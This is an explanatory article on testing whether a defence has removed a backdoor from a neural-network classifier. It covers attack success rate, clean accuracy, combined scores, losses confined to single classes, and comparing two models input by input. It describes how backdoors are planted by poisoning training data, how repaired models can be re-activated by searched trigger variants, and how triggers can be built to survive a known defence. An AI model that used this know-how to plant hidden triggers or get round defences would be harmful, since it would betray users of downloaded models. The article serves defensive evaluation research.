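# How to test whether a neural network backdoor has been removed or kept

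## Backdoors, repair and what has to be shown

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that changes the network's output when an input carries a particular signal, called the trigger. The network behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing does not reveal the rule. Training a large network can take weeks on expensive hardware, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished model from a public repository. Whoever trained the model could have put a backdoor in it. Since 2018 researchers have proposed many defences, some of which try to remove the backdoor from a finished model. Each defence has to be tested to find out whether it worked.

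A backdoored image classifier can handle ordinary photographs about as well as any other network of its size, but return class 0 when a small patch is pasted onto a photograph, whatever the photograph shows. The patch is the trigger, and class 0 is the target label, the output that the attacker wants on triggered inputs. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) used this set-up in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, numbered 0 to 9. Their classifier returned class 0 for 93.8% of the patched test photographs, a percentage known as the attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the percentage of unpatched photographs that the classifier gets right.

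### How a backdoor gets into a model

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the patch attack in *BadNets* (2017) and planted the backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker copies some of the training pictures, adds the trigger patch to the copies and gives them the target label. Training then proceeds as usual and strengthens whatever features predict the labels, including the patch, which predicts the label perfectly on the poisoned pictures.

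In their first experiment, Gu and colleagues used handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger, and tested all 90 ways of making a network mistake one digit for another. On normal digits, the backdoored networks' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's. On digits with the trigger, they gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. A customer who checked such a network on a new set of normal digits would accept it. A similar backdoor also made a traffic-sign network classify a physical stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

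Later attacks vary this recipe. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, separates dirty-label attacks, which change the labels of the poisoned pictures, from clean-label attacks, which leave every label correct. In a clean-label version of the example, the attacker would put patches only on pictures that already belong to class 0, so someone checking the training data would find no wrong labels. Some backdoors respond to the trigger only in pictures of one class, so a tester who tries the patch only on other classes will miss the backdoor.

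How a backdoor can be tested depends on whether its trigger is fixed or input-specific. A fixed trigger, like the patch, is the same on every picture, so a tester with a copy can paste it onto any picture and see what happens. An input-specific trigger is computed from each picture and differs between them. In the Input-Aware attack, one of 20 that *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) puts into a common software framework, a second neural network generates the triggers. To test a backdoor with an input-specific trigger, the tester needs the function that generates it, because a pattern copied from one picture may not work on another.

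### Kinds of repair

*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the term backdoor repair for defences that modify a model after training, often with a small amount of trusted clean data. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the defender had a set of clean pictures 5% the size of the training set.

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which continues the training on clean pictures so that the weights move away from the hidden rule. Another repair, pruning, deletes neurons. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present, so a defender who does not have the trigger can look for neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures and delete them. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) combined the two methods, pruning first and fine-tuning afterwards. It eliminated most backdoors that had a target label, but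 against a traffic-sign backdoor meant to cause any wrong answer, it reduced the attacker's success rate only from 99% to 29%.

Other defenders try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, the best-known such method, searches for a small pattern that makes the model give pictures from every class the same label. The defender then adds that pattern to clean pictures and trains the model to label them correctly, which is called unlearning. Defenders can also use distillation, which trains the backdoored model to imitate a second network. In NAD, the second network is a copy of the backdoored model that the defender has fine-tuned on clean data. The defender then trains the original to match the copy's attention patterns, which are roughly where in a picture its layers respond most.

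### Three models, and who has them

An evaluation can use up to three models. The clean model is a comparable model that never acquired the backdoor. The backdoored model is the model before any defence, and the repaired model is the same model after a defence has changed its weights or structure.

| Model | Picture without patch | Picture with patch | In a laboratory study | For a user who downloaded a model |
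|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | correct class | correct class | researchers train one | normally missing |
| Backdoored | correct class | class 0 | researchers make one | present, if the download has a backdoor |
| Repaired, if the repair worked | correct class | not class 0, ideally the correct class | present | present once the user runs a defence |

Researchers in a laboratory plant the backdoor themselves, so they know the trigger, the target label and which training pictures are poisoned. They can therefore build a clean model that closely matches the backdoored one. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) train what they call a never-poisoned twin by repeating the training run with the same settings and random seed, but with the original picture in place of each poisoned one. Someone who cannot tell which pictures are poisoned has to use an independently trained clean model of the same design.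 Differences between that model and the backdoored one also include the ordinary variation between training runs.

The twin also shows what a repair does to a model that has no backdoor. Xu and colleagues ran eight defences on twins of a patch-backdoored classifier. The benchmark software does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so these twins had up to ten poisoned images among 50,000, too few to install the backdoor. Seven defences lowered the twin's clean accuracy by an average of 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth wrecked the model.

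A user who has downloaded a model knows much less. The user has one file, which may contain a backdoor, and perhaps some clean pictures. Only the attacker knows the trigger and the target label. The user can measure clean accuracy and reject a model that scores badly, but Gu and colleagues showed that a backdoored model passes that check. After a repair, the user can compare two models, but doesn't know whether the original was backdoored and usually has no clean model to compare them with. Without the true trigger, the user can measure the attack success rate only for guessed or reconstructed triggers. If the original model was clean, the repair's only effect may be to damage it, yet most of the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed do not discuss this damage.

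A defence can also do better in the laboratory than in practice if it is tuned with information that only the experimenters have. The pruning method ANP needs a threshold to decide which neurons to remove. In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues set the threshold using the attack success rate on test pictures, which nobody can compute without the trigger. When they switched to a rule that did not use this rate, the damage ANP did to the twin rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. A user should expect damage closer to the second figure.

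The one other person who knows the trigger is an owner who has planted a backdoor as a hidden mark of ownership. This owner wants to show that the backdoor is still there.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Showing that the original trigger no longer works is the easiest part of testing a repaired model. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, six repairs cut the patch trigger's attack success rate from 93.8% to between 1.3% and 4.5%. Even this test has to include clean accuracy, because a defence can also lower the attack success rate by ruining the model.

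The claim that no variant of the trigger works is much stronger. A variant can be as simple as a patch in a different place. Wu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a patch in the top left corner and found that a patch in the top right corner could also set off the backdoor, while a patch at the bottom could not. This regularity disappeared on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Variants can also be found by deliberate search. Zhu and colleagues searched for a faint pattern to lay over the patched pictures shown to their six repaired classifiers, using the same pattern for every picture and changing no pixel by more than 5% of its range. With it, the classifiers again assigned between 93.1% and 97.9% of the pictures to class 0.

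Much of that success probably had little to do with the backdoor. When Zhu and colleagues ran the attack on clean models of the same design, it succeeded 85.0% of the time, against 93.9% for repaired models, averaged over seven attacks and six repairs. The gap was wider on other datasets and network designs, and the overall averages were 61.7% for clean models and 79.3% for repaired ones. Classifiers without a backdoor are also vulnerable to such patterns, so a working variant is evidence of a surviving backdoor only to the extent that it works better than on a clean model.

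A repair may also leave the internal mechanism in place and only cut its connection to the output. Zhu and colleagues compared the activity of the neurons that respond most to the trigger. On triggered pictures, the repaired models still resembled the backdoored ones, even where the attack success rate had fallen almost to zero. The resemblance was especially strong after a repair named FST, which they attributed to FST working mainly by resetting layers of the network. Gu and colleagues had earlier found something similar without any defence. They took a backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained only its final layers, on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network had five classes instead of three, so the old rule could not carry over unchanged. The trigger still cut accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a drop from 72.7% to 70.2% in a network trained without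 a backdoor. The neurons that had responded to the trigger before retraining also still did.

Whether normal behaviour is unchanged has to be tested separately, and overall accuracy is not enough to show it. Song and colleagues describe a repair on a 100-class problem that left an attack success rate of 0.05% and raised overall clean accuracy by 0.72 points. But accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 24 to 26 points, so the repaired model is much worse at its job for a user who needs that class.

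### Why removal is harder to show than retention

One working trigger is enough to show that a model has kept its backdoor. If the model assigns patched pictures to class 0 far more often than a clean model does, the backdoor is there, even if every other trigger fails. The tester does not need the weights or to know how the backdoor works inside the network.

Removal is a claim about every possible trigger. Let *T* be the set of triggers that an attacker might use. For a trigger *t* in that set, let *r*(*t*) be its attack success rate on the repaired model and *c*(*t*) its rate on a clean model. Then:

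- the backdoor remains if *r*(*t*) is clearly above *c*(*t*) for at least one *t* in *T*;
- the backdoor is gone only if *r*(*t*) is no higher than *c*(*t*), within sampling error, for every *t* in *T*.

There are far too many possible triggers to test them all. A patch of three by three pixels has 27 colour values, each with 256 levels, which makes about 10<sup>65</sup> possible patches. Moving the patch, enlarging it or making it depend on the picture adds more. Testing a trigger that doesn't activate a backdoor rules out only that trigger and perhaps similar ones. Some research, such as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), also aims to bring cryptographically undetectable backdoors to modern networks.

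Since testers can only sample from *T*, their results depend heavily on how they choose. An attacker who knows which defence the user will run can design a trigger to survive it, and Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of the defences they surveyed had considered such an attacker. Results also depend on the tester's access to the model. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the repair method that did best against the patch was SAU, after which the original patch succeeded on 1.3% of pictures. When the searchers could only send pictures to the repaired model and read its scores, they found a variant that succeeded on 37.9%, and when they could also use the model's weights, they found one that succeeded on 93.1%. Testers who report a removal therefore have to state which triggers they tried, what access they had, and how a clean model fared under the same search.

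## Attack success rate, clean accuracy and what their averages hide

Most tests of a repaired model start with two percentages, its attack success rate (ASR) and its clean accuracy. Researchers differ in which pictures they include when calculating ASR. Two repaired models with the same percentages can also differ a lot in how they classify triggered pictures and in which classes they have become worse at recognizing.

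### Which triggered pictures to count

Abad and colleagues define ASR as the number of backdoor activations divided by the number of triggered inputs. Taken literally, that includes pictures that already belong to the target class. A model without a backdoor also correctly labels these as the target class, so no repair can bring the rate to zero without harming the model. With ten equally common classes, the lowest rate to hope for is about 10%, and with 100 classes it is about 1%. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only pictures whose true label differs from the target. *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) counts only pictures from the source classes, the classes the attacker wants the model to get wrong. A tester can also drop pictures that the model got wrong without the trigger, since the trigger did not cause those errors.

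A made-up example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose someone tests a repaired model on 10,000 photographs, 1,000 from each of ten classes, with class 0 as the target label. Without the patch, the model labels 8,280 of the 9,000 photographs outside class 0 correctly and 90 as class 0. With the patch, it labels as class 0 the same 90, another 180 that it had labelled correctly, and 950 of the 1,000 photographs that belong to class 0.

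| Patched photographs counted | Number counted | Given class 0 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 1,220 | 12.2% |
| Only those outside class 0 | 9,000 | 270 | 3.0% |
| Only those outside class 0 that the model got right without the patch | 8,280 | 180 | 2.2% |

Two papers could correctly report ASRs of 12.2% and 3.0% for this model. In experiments by Abad and colleagues on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the defences NAD and PDB left ASRs of roughly 10% to 18%. If the count included digits from the target class, a model whose backdoor had been completely removed would still have an ASR of about 10%, so the ASRs near 10% may mean that no working backdoor remained.

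If a backdoor works on only one source class, averaging the attack success rate (ASR) over all non-target classes makes it look too weak. A trigger that succeeds on every picture from just one of nine non-target classes has an ASR of 11% over all nine and 100% over its source class. Counting only the source class leaves a smaller sample. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures per class, so the 3.67% ASR that Zhu, Tang and colleagues measured after one repair has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either way. Dropping pictures that the model already got wrong gives each model a different test set, because models make different errors, unless the tester fixes one set for all of them. Text generators often have no target label, so testers may search the output for a fixed string instead.

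### What to compare the rate with

An ASR of 3% doesn't by itself show that a backdoor remains. Even a model without a backdoor would put some triggered pictures in class 0, because it confuses their true class with class 0 or because the patch covers the part of the picture that mattered. To measure this, the tester shows the same triggered pictures to a clean model. If the clean model puts 1% of them in class 0, a backdoor may explain the other two percentage points. If it also puts 3% there, the test has found no sign of a backdoor.

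Testers have to apply the same trigger to the clean model, because some triggers work on almost any model. Zhu, Liang and Wu's optimised patterns reached 85% on clean models (see the previous section). AdvDoor, one of the five attacks that Abad and colleagues ran, uses a universal adversarial perturbation, which is a single pattern computed to mislead a model on many different pictures. A clean model may well respond to it too, but their table of undefended models gives no ASR for clean training, so readers can't subtract that response.

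The tester also needs the backdoored model's ASR from before the repair. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, AdvDoor's ASR was between 0% and 0.07% before any defence, so a low ASR afterwards would not show that the defence worked. WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the picture, had an initial ASR of 34% to 48% on CIFAR-100. Reducing that to 30% is a much smaller achievement than reducing a patch trigger's ASR from 97% to 30%.

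Clean accuracy has to be reported with ASR because a ruined model can have almost any ASR. Abad and colleagues ran defences on ImageNet-1K models trained without poisoned data, so the models had no backdoor, yet after NAD the average ASR was 50.0%. The average accuracy was 0.1%, which is what a model scores on 1,000 classes if it gives every picture the same label. The ASR of such a model is 100% if that label is the target and zero otherwise. The average would therefore be 50% if half of the collapsed models gave every picture the target label. The other averages for NAD and for Reback, a defence that collapsed in the same way, fit this explanation. They were 42.9% (three in seven), 50.0% (one in two), 57.1% (four in seven) and 62.5% (five in eight).

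Zhu, Tang and colleagues showed how a model can lose its backdoor and its usefulness together. They took a backdoored CIFAR-10 network with 92% clean accuracy and 99% ASR and retrained it briefly on 1,000 clean pictures, mislabelling 100 of them in one run, 200 in the next, and so on up to all 1,000. As the number of wrong labels rose, both accuracy and ASR fell almost to zero, with ASR falling slightly faster. Their repair method, SEAM, starts with this step, then retrains the network on correctly labelled pictures to restore its accuracy.

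### Robust accuracy

A low ASR shows only that triggered pictures rarely receive the target label. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the percentage of triggered pictures that receive their true label. Suppose a repaired model is tested on 100 triggered pictures and gives the target label to 3, the correct label to 60 and another wrong label to the remaining 37. Its ASR is 3% and its robust accuracy is 60%. If the same model labels 92% of the pictures correctly without the trigger, the trigger still lowers its accuracy by 32 percentage points. An attacker who wanted a car to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign has mostly failed, but the car may still not recognize a stop sign that carries the trigger.

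Some of those 32 points may again be unrelated to the backdoor, because a patch can cover a part of the picture that the model needs to classify it. The clean model's accuracy on the same triggered pictures measures that effect.

Wu and colleagues note that ASR and robust accuracy can add up to at most 100%. This holds only if the tester leaves out pictures from the target class. When a model correctly classifies a triggered picture from that class, the picture counts towards both percentages. With those pictures included, a perfect model tested on ten equally sized classes would have 10% ASR and 100% robust accuracy.

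The gap between 100% and the sum of attack success rate and robust accuracy is the share of triggered pictures given some other wrong label, 37% in the example. Wu and colleagues use this gap to measure how well a defence restores correct answers. Across the defences they tested, it was smallest on CIFAR-10 and increased in order on GTSRB (a German traffic-sign collection with 43 classes), CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They conclude that correct answers are harder to restore when there are more classes. But ordinary errors probably explain much of the difference. In their benchmark, a normally trained network of the same design gets 93.7% of CIFAR-10 right but only 71.0% of CIFAR-100 and 57.8% of Tiny ImageNet, so even a perfect repair would leave about 42% of triggered Tiny ImageNet pictures wrong. Comparing robust accuracy with clean accuracy on the same pictures accounts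 for these ordinary errors.

### Scores that combine security and accuracy

Researchers who compare many defences often want one number for each. *BackdoorBench* uses the Defense Effectiveness Rate (DER), which first appeared with a fine-tuning method named FT-SAM:

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

Both falls are fractions, so a fall of 94 percentage points is 0.94. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Because of the two max terms, a rise in clean accuracy or ASR counts as no change.

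Suppose a backdoored model has 95% clean accuracy and 99% ASR. Repair A leaves it with 93% and 5%, and repair B with 88% and 0%. The falls in ASR are 94 and 99 points, and the falls in accuracy are 2 and 7 points:

- repair A: (0.94 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.96
- repair B: (0.99 − 0.07 + 1) / 2 = 0.96

The formula treats one point of ASR as equal to one point of accuracy. But repair B more than doubles the model's error rate on clean pictures, from 5% to 12%, while repair A leaves a trigger that works one time in twenty. Someone sorting holiday photographs would probably choose A and someone controlling access to a building might choose B, but neither can make that choice from the score.

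Low DER scores are also easy to misread, because a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One backdoored CIFAR-100 model in Song and colleagues' experiments had 66.4% clean accuracy and 88.9% ASR. A defence that made it give every picture the same non-target label would cut its ASR to zero and its clean accuracy to 1%, but would score 0.62, higher than leaving the model alone.

The highest possible defence effectiveness rating (DER) depends on the attack success rate (ASR) before the defence is applied. Abad and colleagues trained a WaNet backdoor into one CIFAR-100 network with an ASR of 47.9%, so a perfect defence against it would get a DER of only 0.74. Wu and colleagues found that most defences had a high DER against BadNets patches and a low one against Blended, which lays a faint image over the whole picture. A difference in starting ASR could produce part of such a gap, so DER is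 hard to interpret without the starting ASRs.

Wu and colleagues added a variant of DER, the Robust Improvement Rate, which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy. The two scores can differ a good deal. If the model with 3% ASR and 60% robust accuracy had 94% ASR and 5% robust accuracy before the repair, and the repair lowered its clean accuracy by 2 points, its DER is 0.945 and its Robust Improvement Rate is 0.765. The second score is lower because it does not count a picture's move from the target label to another wrong label as an improvement.

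Zhu, Tang and colleagues use a different score, named fidelity:

fidelity = (clean accuracy after − ASR after) / clean accuracy before

One CIFAR-10 network had 95.11% clean accuracy before SEAM and 94.25% afterwards, with a remaining ASR of 3.67%. Its fidelity score is (94.25 − 3.67) / 95.11, or 95.24%. The score can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. It was negative for Neural Cleanse on two MNIST networks, where the ASR after the repair must have exceeded clean accuracy. It was slightly above 100% for Fine-Pruning on two others, which is possible only if clean accuracy rose.

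Fidelity handles ruined models better than DER does. A network that gives every CIFAR-10 picture the same non-target label scores about 10%, and an untouched network with a strong backdoor scores around zero. But repairs A and B tie again, at 92.6%, because fidelity, like DER, counts a point of ASR the same as a point of clean accuracy. It also leaves out the ASR before the repair, so a defence can score close to 100% against an attack that never worked.

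The fidelity score can also hide why a repair did poorly. Zhu, Tang and colleagues tested three repairs on models from TrojAI, a competition run by the US standards agency NIST, using clean data equal to about 0.1% of the training set. In the competition's seventh round, SEAM's average fidelity was 92.7%, Fine-Pruning's was 67.1% and Neural Cleanse's was 61.9%. A fidelity of 62% could mean that the backdoor still works on more than a third of triggered pictures, or that it is gone and the model has lost more than a third of its accuracy.

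A defender without the trigger can't compute any of these scores. Yan, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *DHBE* that the only cautious choice is then the strongest repair setting, but stronger settings reduce accuracy more. In their CIFAR-10 tests, Fine-Pruning and NAD lost about 10% accuracy when set strong enough to remove every backdoor in the comparison. Repairs of this type lost about 5% when removing a backdoor triggered by a patch of two by two pixels, and more when the patch was five by five. In this comparison, which the researchers designed, their own method lost less than 1%.

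### Losses confined to a few classes

Clean accuracy is an average over classes, and Song and colleagues studied what that average can conceal. They compare each class before and after the repair. Let *A*<sub>c</sub> be the model's clean accuracy on class *c*. Then:

- the change in the class is *R*<sub>c</sub> = *A*<sub>c</sub>(after) − *A*<sub>c</sub>(before);
- the preservation loss is *D*<sub>c</sub> = max(0, −*R*<sub>c</sub>), which is zero if the class stayed the same or improved;
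- the gain is *G*<sub>c</sub> = max(0, *R*<sub>c</sub>).

If *w*<sub>c</sub> is the share of test pictures that belong to class *c*, the change in overall clean accuracy is the weighted sum of the changes in the classes:

change in overall accuracy = Σ *w*<sub>c</sub>*R*<sub>c</sub> = Σ *w*<sub>c</sub>*G*<sub>c</sub> − Σ *w*<sub>c</sub>*D*<sub>c</sub>

Overall accuracy can hide a large loss in one class. If there are *C* equally common classes and one loses δ points while the rest stay the same, overall accuracy falls by δ/*C*. A 25-point loss in one class therefore lowers overall accuracy by 2.5 points with ten classes, but by only 0.25 points with 100.

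A gain in one class can also hide a loss in another. If one class loses δ points and another gains δ, overall accuracy is the same as if the repair had changed nothing. A repaired traffic-sign model could get worse at recognizing stop signs and better at recognizing parking signs with no change in overall accuracy, though its owner would not accept that exchange.

A full list of losses is long when there are 100 classes, so Song and colleagues also give two summaries. The worst-class loss is the largest *D*<sub>c</sub>. It cannot distinguish a repair that damages one class from a repair that damages many, so they add a tail loss, which in their main analysis is the average over the worst-affected fifth of the classes. Consider 20 classes. If one loses 30 points and the others nothing, the worst-class loss is 30 and the tail loss, over four classes, is 7.5. If four classes lose 30, 28, 26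 and 24 points, the worst-class loss is still 30 but the tail loss is 27. Their general formula, for a tail that leaves out a share α of the classes, is:

tail loss = min over η of [ η + Σ max(0, *D*<sub>c</sub> − η) / ((1 − α)*C*) ]

With α = 0.8, this gives the average over the worst fifth of the classes, even when a fifth is not a whole number, as with the 43 classes of GTSRB. Every class counts equally, however few test pictures it has.

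Song and colleagues applied these measures to three datasets, three attacks and six repairs. They trained one backdoored model for each dataset and attack, then ran each repair on it three times, each time with a different random set of clean pictures. Each run produced several candidate models, for example after different numbers of training rounds. They chose the candidate with the highest overall clean accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 10%, then looked at its individual classes. The models they examined are therefore the ones that would look best in an ordinary paper. Two repairs never reduced the ASR of the Input-Aware attack to 10% or less, which left 48 of the 54 combinations. The table shows seven of them, with changes and losses in percentage points.

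| Dataset | Attack | Repair | ASR after | Change in overall accuracy | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | Fine-tuning | 9.83% | +0.93 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | ANP | 5.07% | −1.20 | 8.78 | 15.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | NAD | 3.76% | −6.71 | 16.93 | 18.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | ANP | 5.73% | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Input-Aware | Fine-Pruning | 8.35% | +5.17 | 3.60 | 9.67 |
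| CIFAR-100 | Input-Aware | D3 | 0.05% | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |
| GTSRB | Input-Aware | I-BAU | 0.85% | +0.69 | 6.60 | 25.19 |

The D3 row is the 100-class case from the previous section, in which one class lost 24 to 26 points while overall accuracy rose. D3 is a repair that pushes the model's weights away from their backdoored starting point. Its DER here is 0.93, the highest possible with a starting ASR of 86.25%. But 20 classes lost an average of 11.13 points each, or about 223 points in total. The changes in all 100 classes add up to a gain of 72 points, so other classes must have gained at least 295 points between them, which doesn't help users who depend on the damaged classes.

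It is hard to predict which class a repair will harm most. In 36 of the 48 combinations, the target class was not the worst affected in any repetition, and in the D3 case it lost only one point. But a repair that teaches a model to avoid answering with the target class could also make it miss real members of that class. This happened with ANP on CIFAR-100, where the class that lost 52 points was the target.

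Different repairs also damaged different classes. For each pair of repairs, Song and colleagues compared the lists of worst-affected classes by dividing the number of classes on both lists by the number on at least one. The median was 0.22, where 1 means identical lists. Two random lists of 20 classes out of 100 would score about 0.11, so the lists overlapped somewhat more than chance, but not enough for a tester to check only a fixed set of fragile classes.

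The losses also varied in how many classes they affected. On CIFAR-10 with the BadNets patch, NAD and ANP had similar worst-class losses, at 18.00 and 15.53 points. ANP's losses were nearly all in the target class, and no other class lost more than about 2 points on average. NAD caused large losses in several classes.

Some of the smaller figures may be due to chance, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test pictures per class. If a repair made one picture in ten newly wrong and another one in ten newly right, at random across all classes, overall accuracy would stay the same, but the worst class would lose about 11 points and the worst 20 would lose about 6 on average. Random changes like these could produce the 9.67 and 3.60 points for Fine-Pruning. The 25 and 52 points and D3's tail loss of 11.13 are far outside that range. To find how many predictions actually changed, a tester has to compare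 the two models' outputs on each input. Without this check, a tail loss above zero proves little, since the average of the largest losses is positive whenever any class gets worse.

Song and colleagues found that the pattern did not depend on class 0 being the target. With classes 3 and 6 as targets, D3 again raised overall accuracy slightly on the Input-Aware model, by 0.65 points or less, while the tail loss stayed above 11 points. Giving every class equal weight in the accuracy figure did not reveal the losses. On GTSRB, whose classes differ in size, 14 of 16 combinations kept or improved this equally weighted accuracy and still had losses in the tail, because gains in some classes can still offset losses in others. The network's design strongly affected the size of the tail loss. After ANP repaired a WaNet model on CIFAR-100, the loss was 2.63 points on one design and 15.42 on another.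 A tester therefore can't assume that a class-wise result from a published benchmark holds for a different model.

### What published tests report

Many defence papers don't report clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 of them. Among those from AI conferences, about 65% reported ASR and 48% reported clean accuracy. Among those from security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%. Some of the defences only detect poisoned data or backdoored models, and other measures suit those. But if a paper about repairing models reports ASR without clean accuracy, the repair may have ruined the model. About 5% of the papers reported how long the defence takes to run.

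The test conditions were also narrow. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, according to the review's introduction. Its conclusion gives 73% as the share tested only on these datasets, which is less plausible because the review also found that most defences were tested on three datasets. About 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, and the newest of the five most common dates from 2021.

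Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own and found that good results on small datasets often did not carry over to larger ones. NAD was the best defence overall on CIFAR-100, with an ASR of around 25% and reasonable accuracy, but it reduced ImageNet-1K models to 0.1% accuracy. They used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made several defences look worse than they could be. The results still show how the defences perform for users who don't change those settings.

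A single run is also a weak basis for estimating ASR. When one study repeated a CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defence, clean accuracy hardly changed for most defences, but ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half. The study recommends repeating each experiment and reporting the spread along with the average.

They also advise researchers to run every defence on a model that has no backdoor and report the clean accuracy. In their CIFAR-100 results, four network designs averaged 79.9% accuracy after ordinary clean training. With no poisoned data, the average was 68.3% with NAD and 39.6% with I-BAU, a repair that trains the model to resist patterns computed to fool it. When a fifth of the training data was poisoned, the I-BAU average was almost the same, at 38.2%. So nearly all of the accuracy lost with I-BAU came from running the defence, whether or not there was a backdoor to remove.

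This damage varies a great deal between methods and settings. Zhu, Tang and colleagues ran SEAM on four clean CIFAR-10 networks, which lost about one point of accuracy on average. Both teams give only overall accuracy for their clean models, so a large loss in one class could be hidden there too. Song and colleagues looked at every class but repaired only backdoored models, so it is unclear whether one class lost 25 points because D3 removed a backdoor or because D3 harms some class in any model. A researcher could find out by also running D3 on a clean model and comparing the losses class by class.

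## Comparing two models' outputs input by input

A repair can leave a class's accuracy unchanged even if the model now misclassifies ten pictures it used to get right, as long as it also gets right ten others in that class that it used to misclassify. A tester can find such changes by comparing the two models' outputs on each picture. Some measures compare only the labels, and others also compare the confidence scores.

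### How far two models can disagree

Label disagreement, also called churn, is the share of inputs to which two models give different labels. If a backdoored model labels 94% of clean test pictures correctly and the repaired model labels 92% correctly, their churn can be anywhere from 2% to 14%.

Churn, the share of inputs that the two models label differently, is at least the difference in their accuracy. Out of 100 pictures, the backdoored model gets 94 right and the repaired model 92. Even if all 92 are among the 94, the models label the other two pictures differently, because only the backdoored model gets them right. In that case, churn is exactly 2% if the models give the same wrong label to each of the six pictures that both get wrong.

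The upper bound comes from the errors. A picture has only one correct label, so two models that label it differently can't both be right. The backdoored model is wrong on six pictures and the repaired model on eight, so they can disagree on at most 14. They reach 14 if no picture is among both models' errors. For accuracies *a* and *b*, written as fractions, the general rule is:

|*a* − *b*| ≤ churn ≤ (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)

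Churn also can't exceed 1. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives a similar example, in which two models with accuracies of 90% and 91% can have a churn of anywhere from 1% to 19%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves the upper bound and notes that two imperfect models can have zero churn if they make identical mistakes. A tester therefore has to measure churn directly, because accuracy only bounds it.

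Here is one way the two models could behave on 1,000 pictures:

| | Repaired model right | Repaired model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model right | 890 | 50 | 940 |
| Backdoored model wrong | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

On a test set of 1,000 pictures, the repaired model got 20 fewer right than the original, because the repair made 50 pictures newly wrong and 30 newly right. Both models got another 30 wrong. Churn, the share of pictures that the two models label differently, is 8% if they give the same wrong label to each of those 30, and 11% if they give different wrong labels to all of them. The 30 predictions that the repair fixed may not help a user who relied on the 50 it broke.

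### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree on most pictures simply because both are usually right. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare people's answers to questionnaires, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 if the models always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as two independent models would. A tester can compute it from the labels or from whether each answer is right, and the two values can differ widely. In the example with 8% churn, the models give the same label to 92% of the pictures. If each model uses ten labels about equally often, chance agreement is about 10%, and kappa for the labels is about (0.92 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.91.

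Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used the second version to compare image classifiers with people, and named it error consistency. It counts two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. If the models have accuracies *a* and *b* and their errors are independent, they agree by chance on this share of pictures:

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

For accuracies of 94% and 92%, the agreement expected by chance is 87.0%. Observed agreement is again 92%, so error consistency is (0.92 − 0.8696) / 0.1304, or 0.39. The two models' labels look almost the same because most pictures are easy. Error consistency is lower because it depends much more on whether the models fail on the same pictures.

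Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa for models of equal accuracy as the share of pictures on which the second model copies the first model's outcome, right or wrong. On the rest, the second model is right or wrong at random, at the same overall rate.

When the accuracies differ, this reading no longer holds exactly, and the difference also limits how high error consistency can go. With accuracies of 94% and 92%, it cannot exceed 0.85, even if the repaired model repeats every error of the backdoored one and adds two more per 100 pictures. Error consistency is zero if exactly one model is perfect and undefined if both are.

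Error consistency is also imprecise when both models make few errors. Klein and colleagues recommend using a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty. The tester draws pictures at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original, then recalculates kappa. The tester repeats this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In the example, the range would be roughly 0.28 to 0.49 for 1,000 pictures and 0.35 to 0.42 for 10,000. Klein and colleagues applied their method to published comparisons of vision models with people and found that many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

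When the backdoor is strong, plain label agreement is a better measure on triggered pictures than kappa or error consistency. Suppose the backdoored model assigns class 0 to every triggered picture and the repaired model assigns it to 70% of them. The models agree on 70% of the pictures, but chance agreement is also 70% because the backdoored model always answers class 0. Kappa is therefore zero, although the backdoor still works on most pictures. Error consistency is also zero if none of the pictures come from class 0, because the backdoored model is then wrong on all of them.

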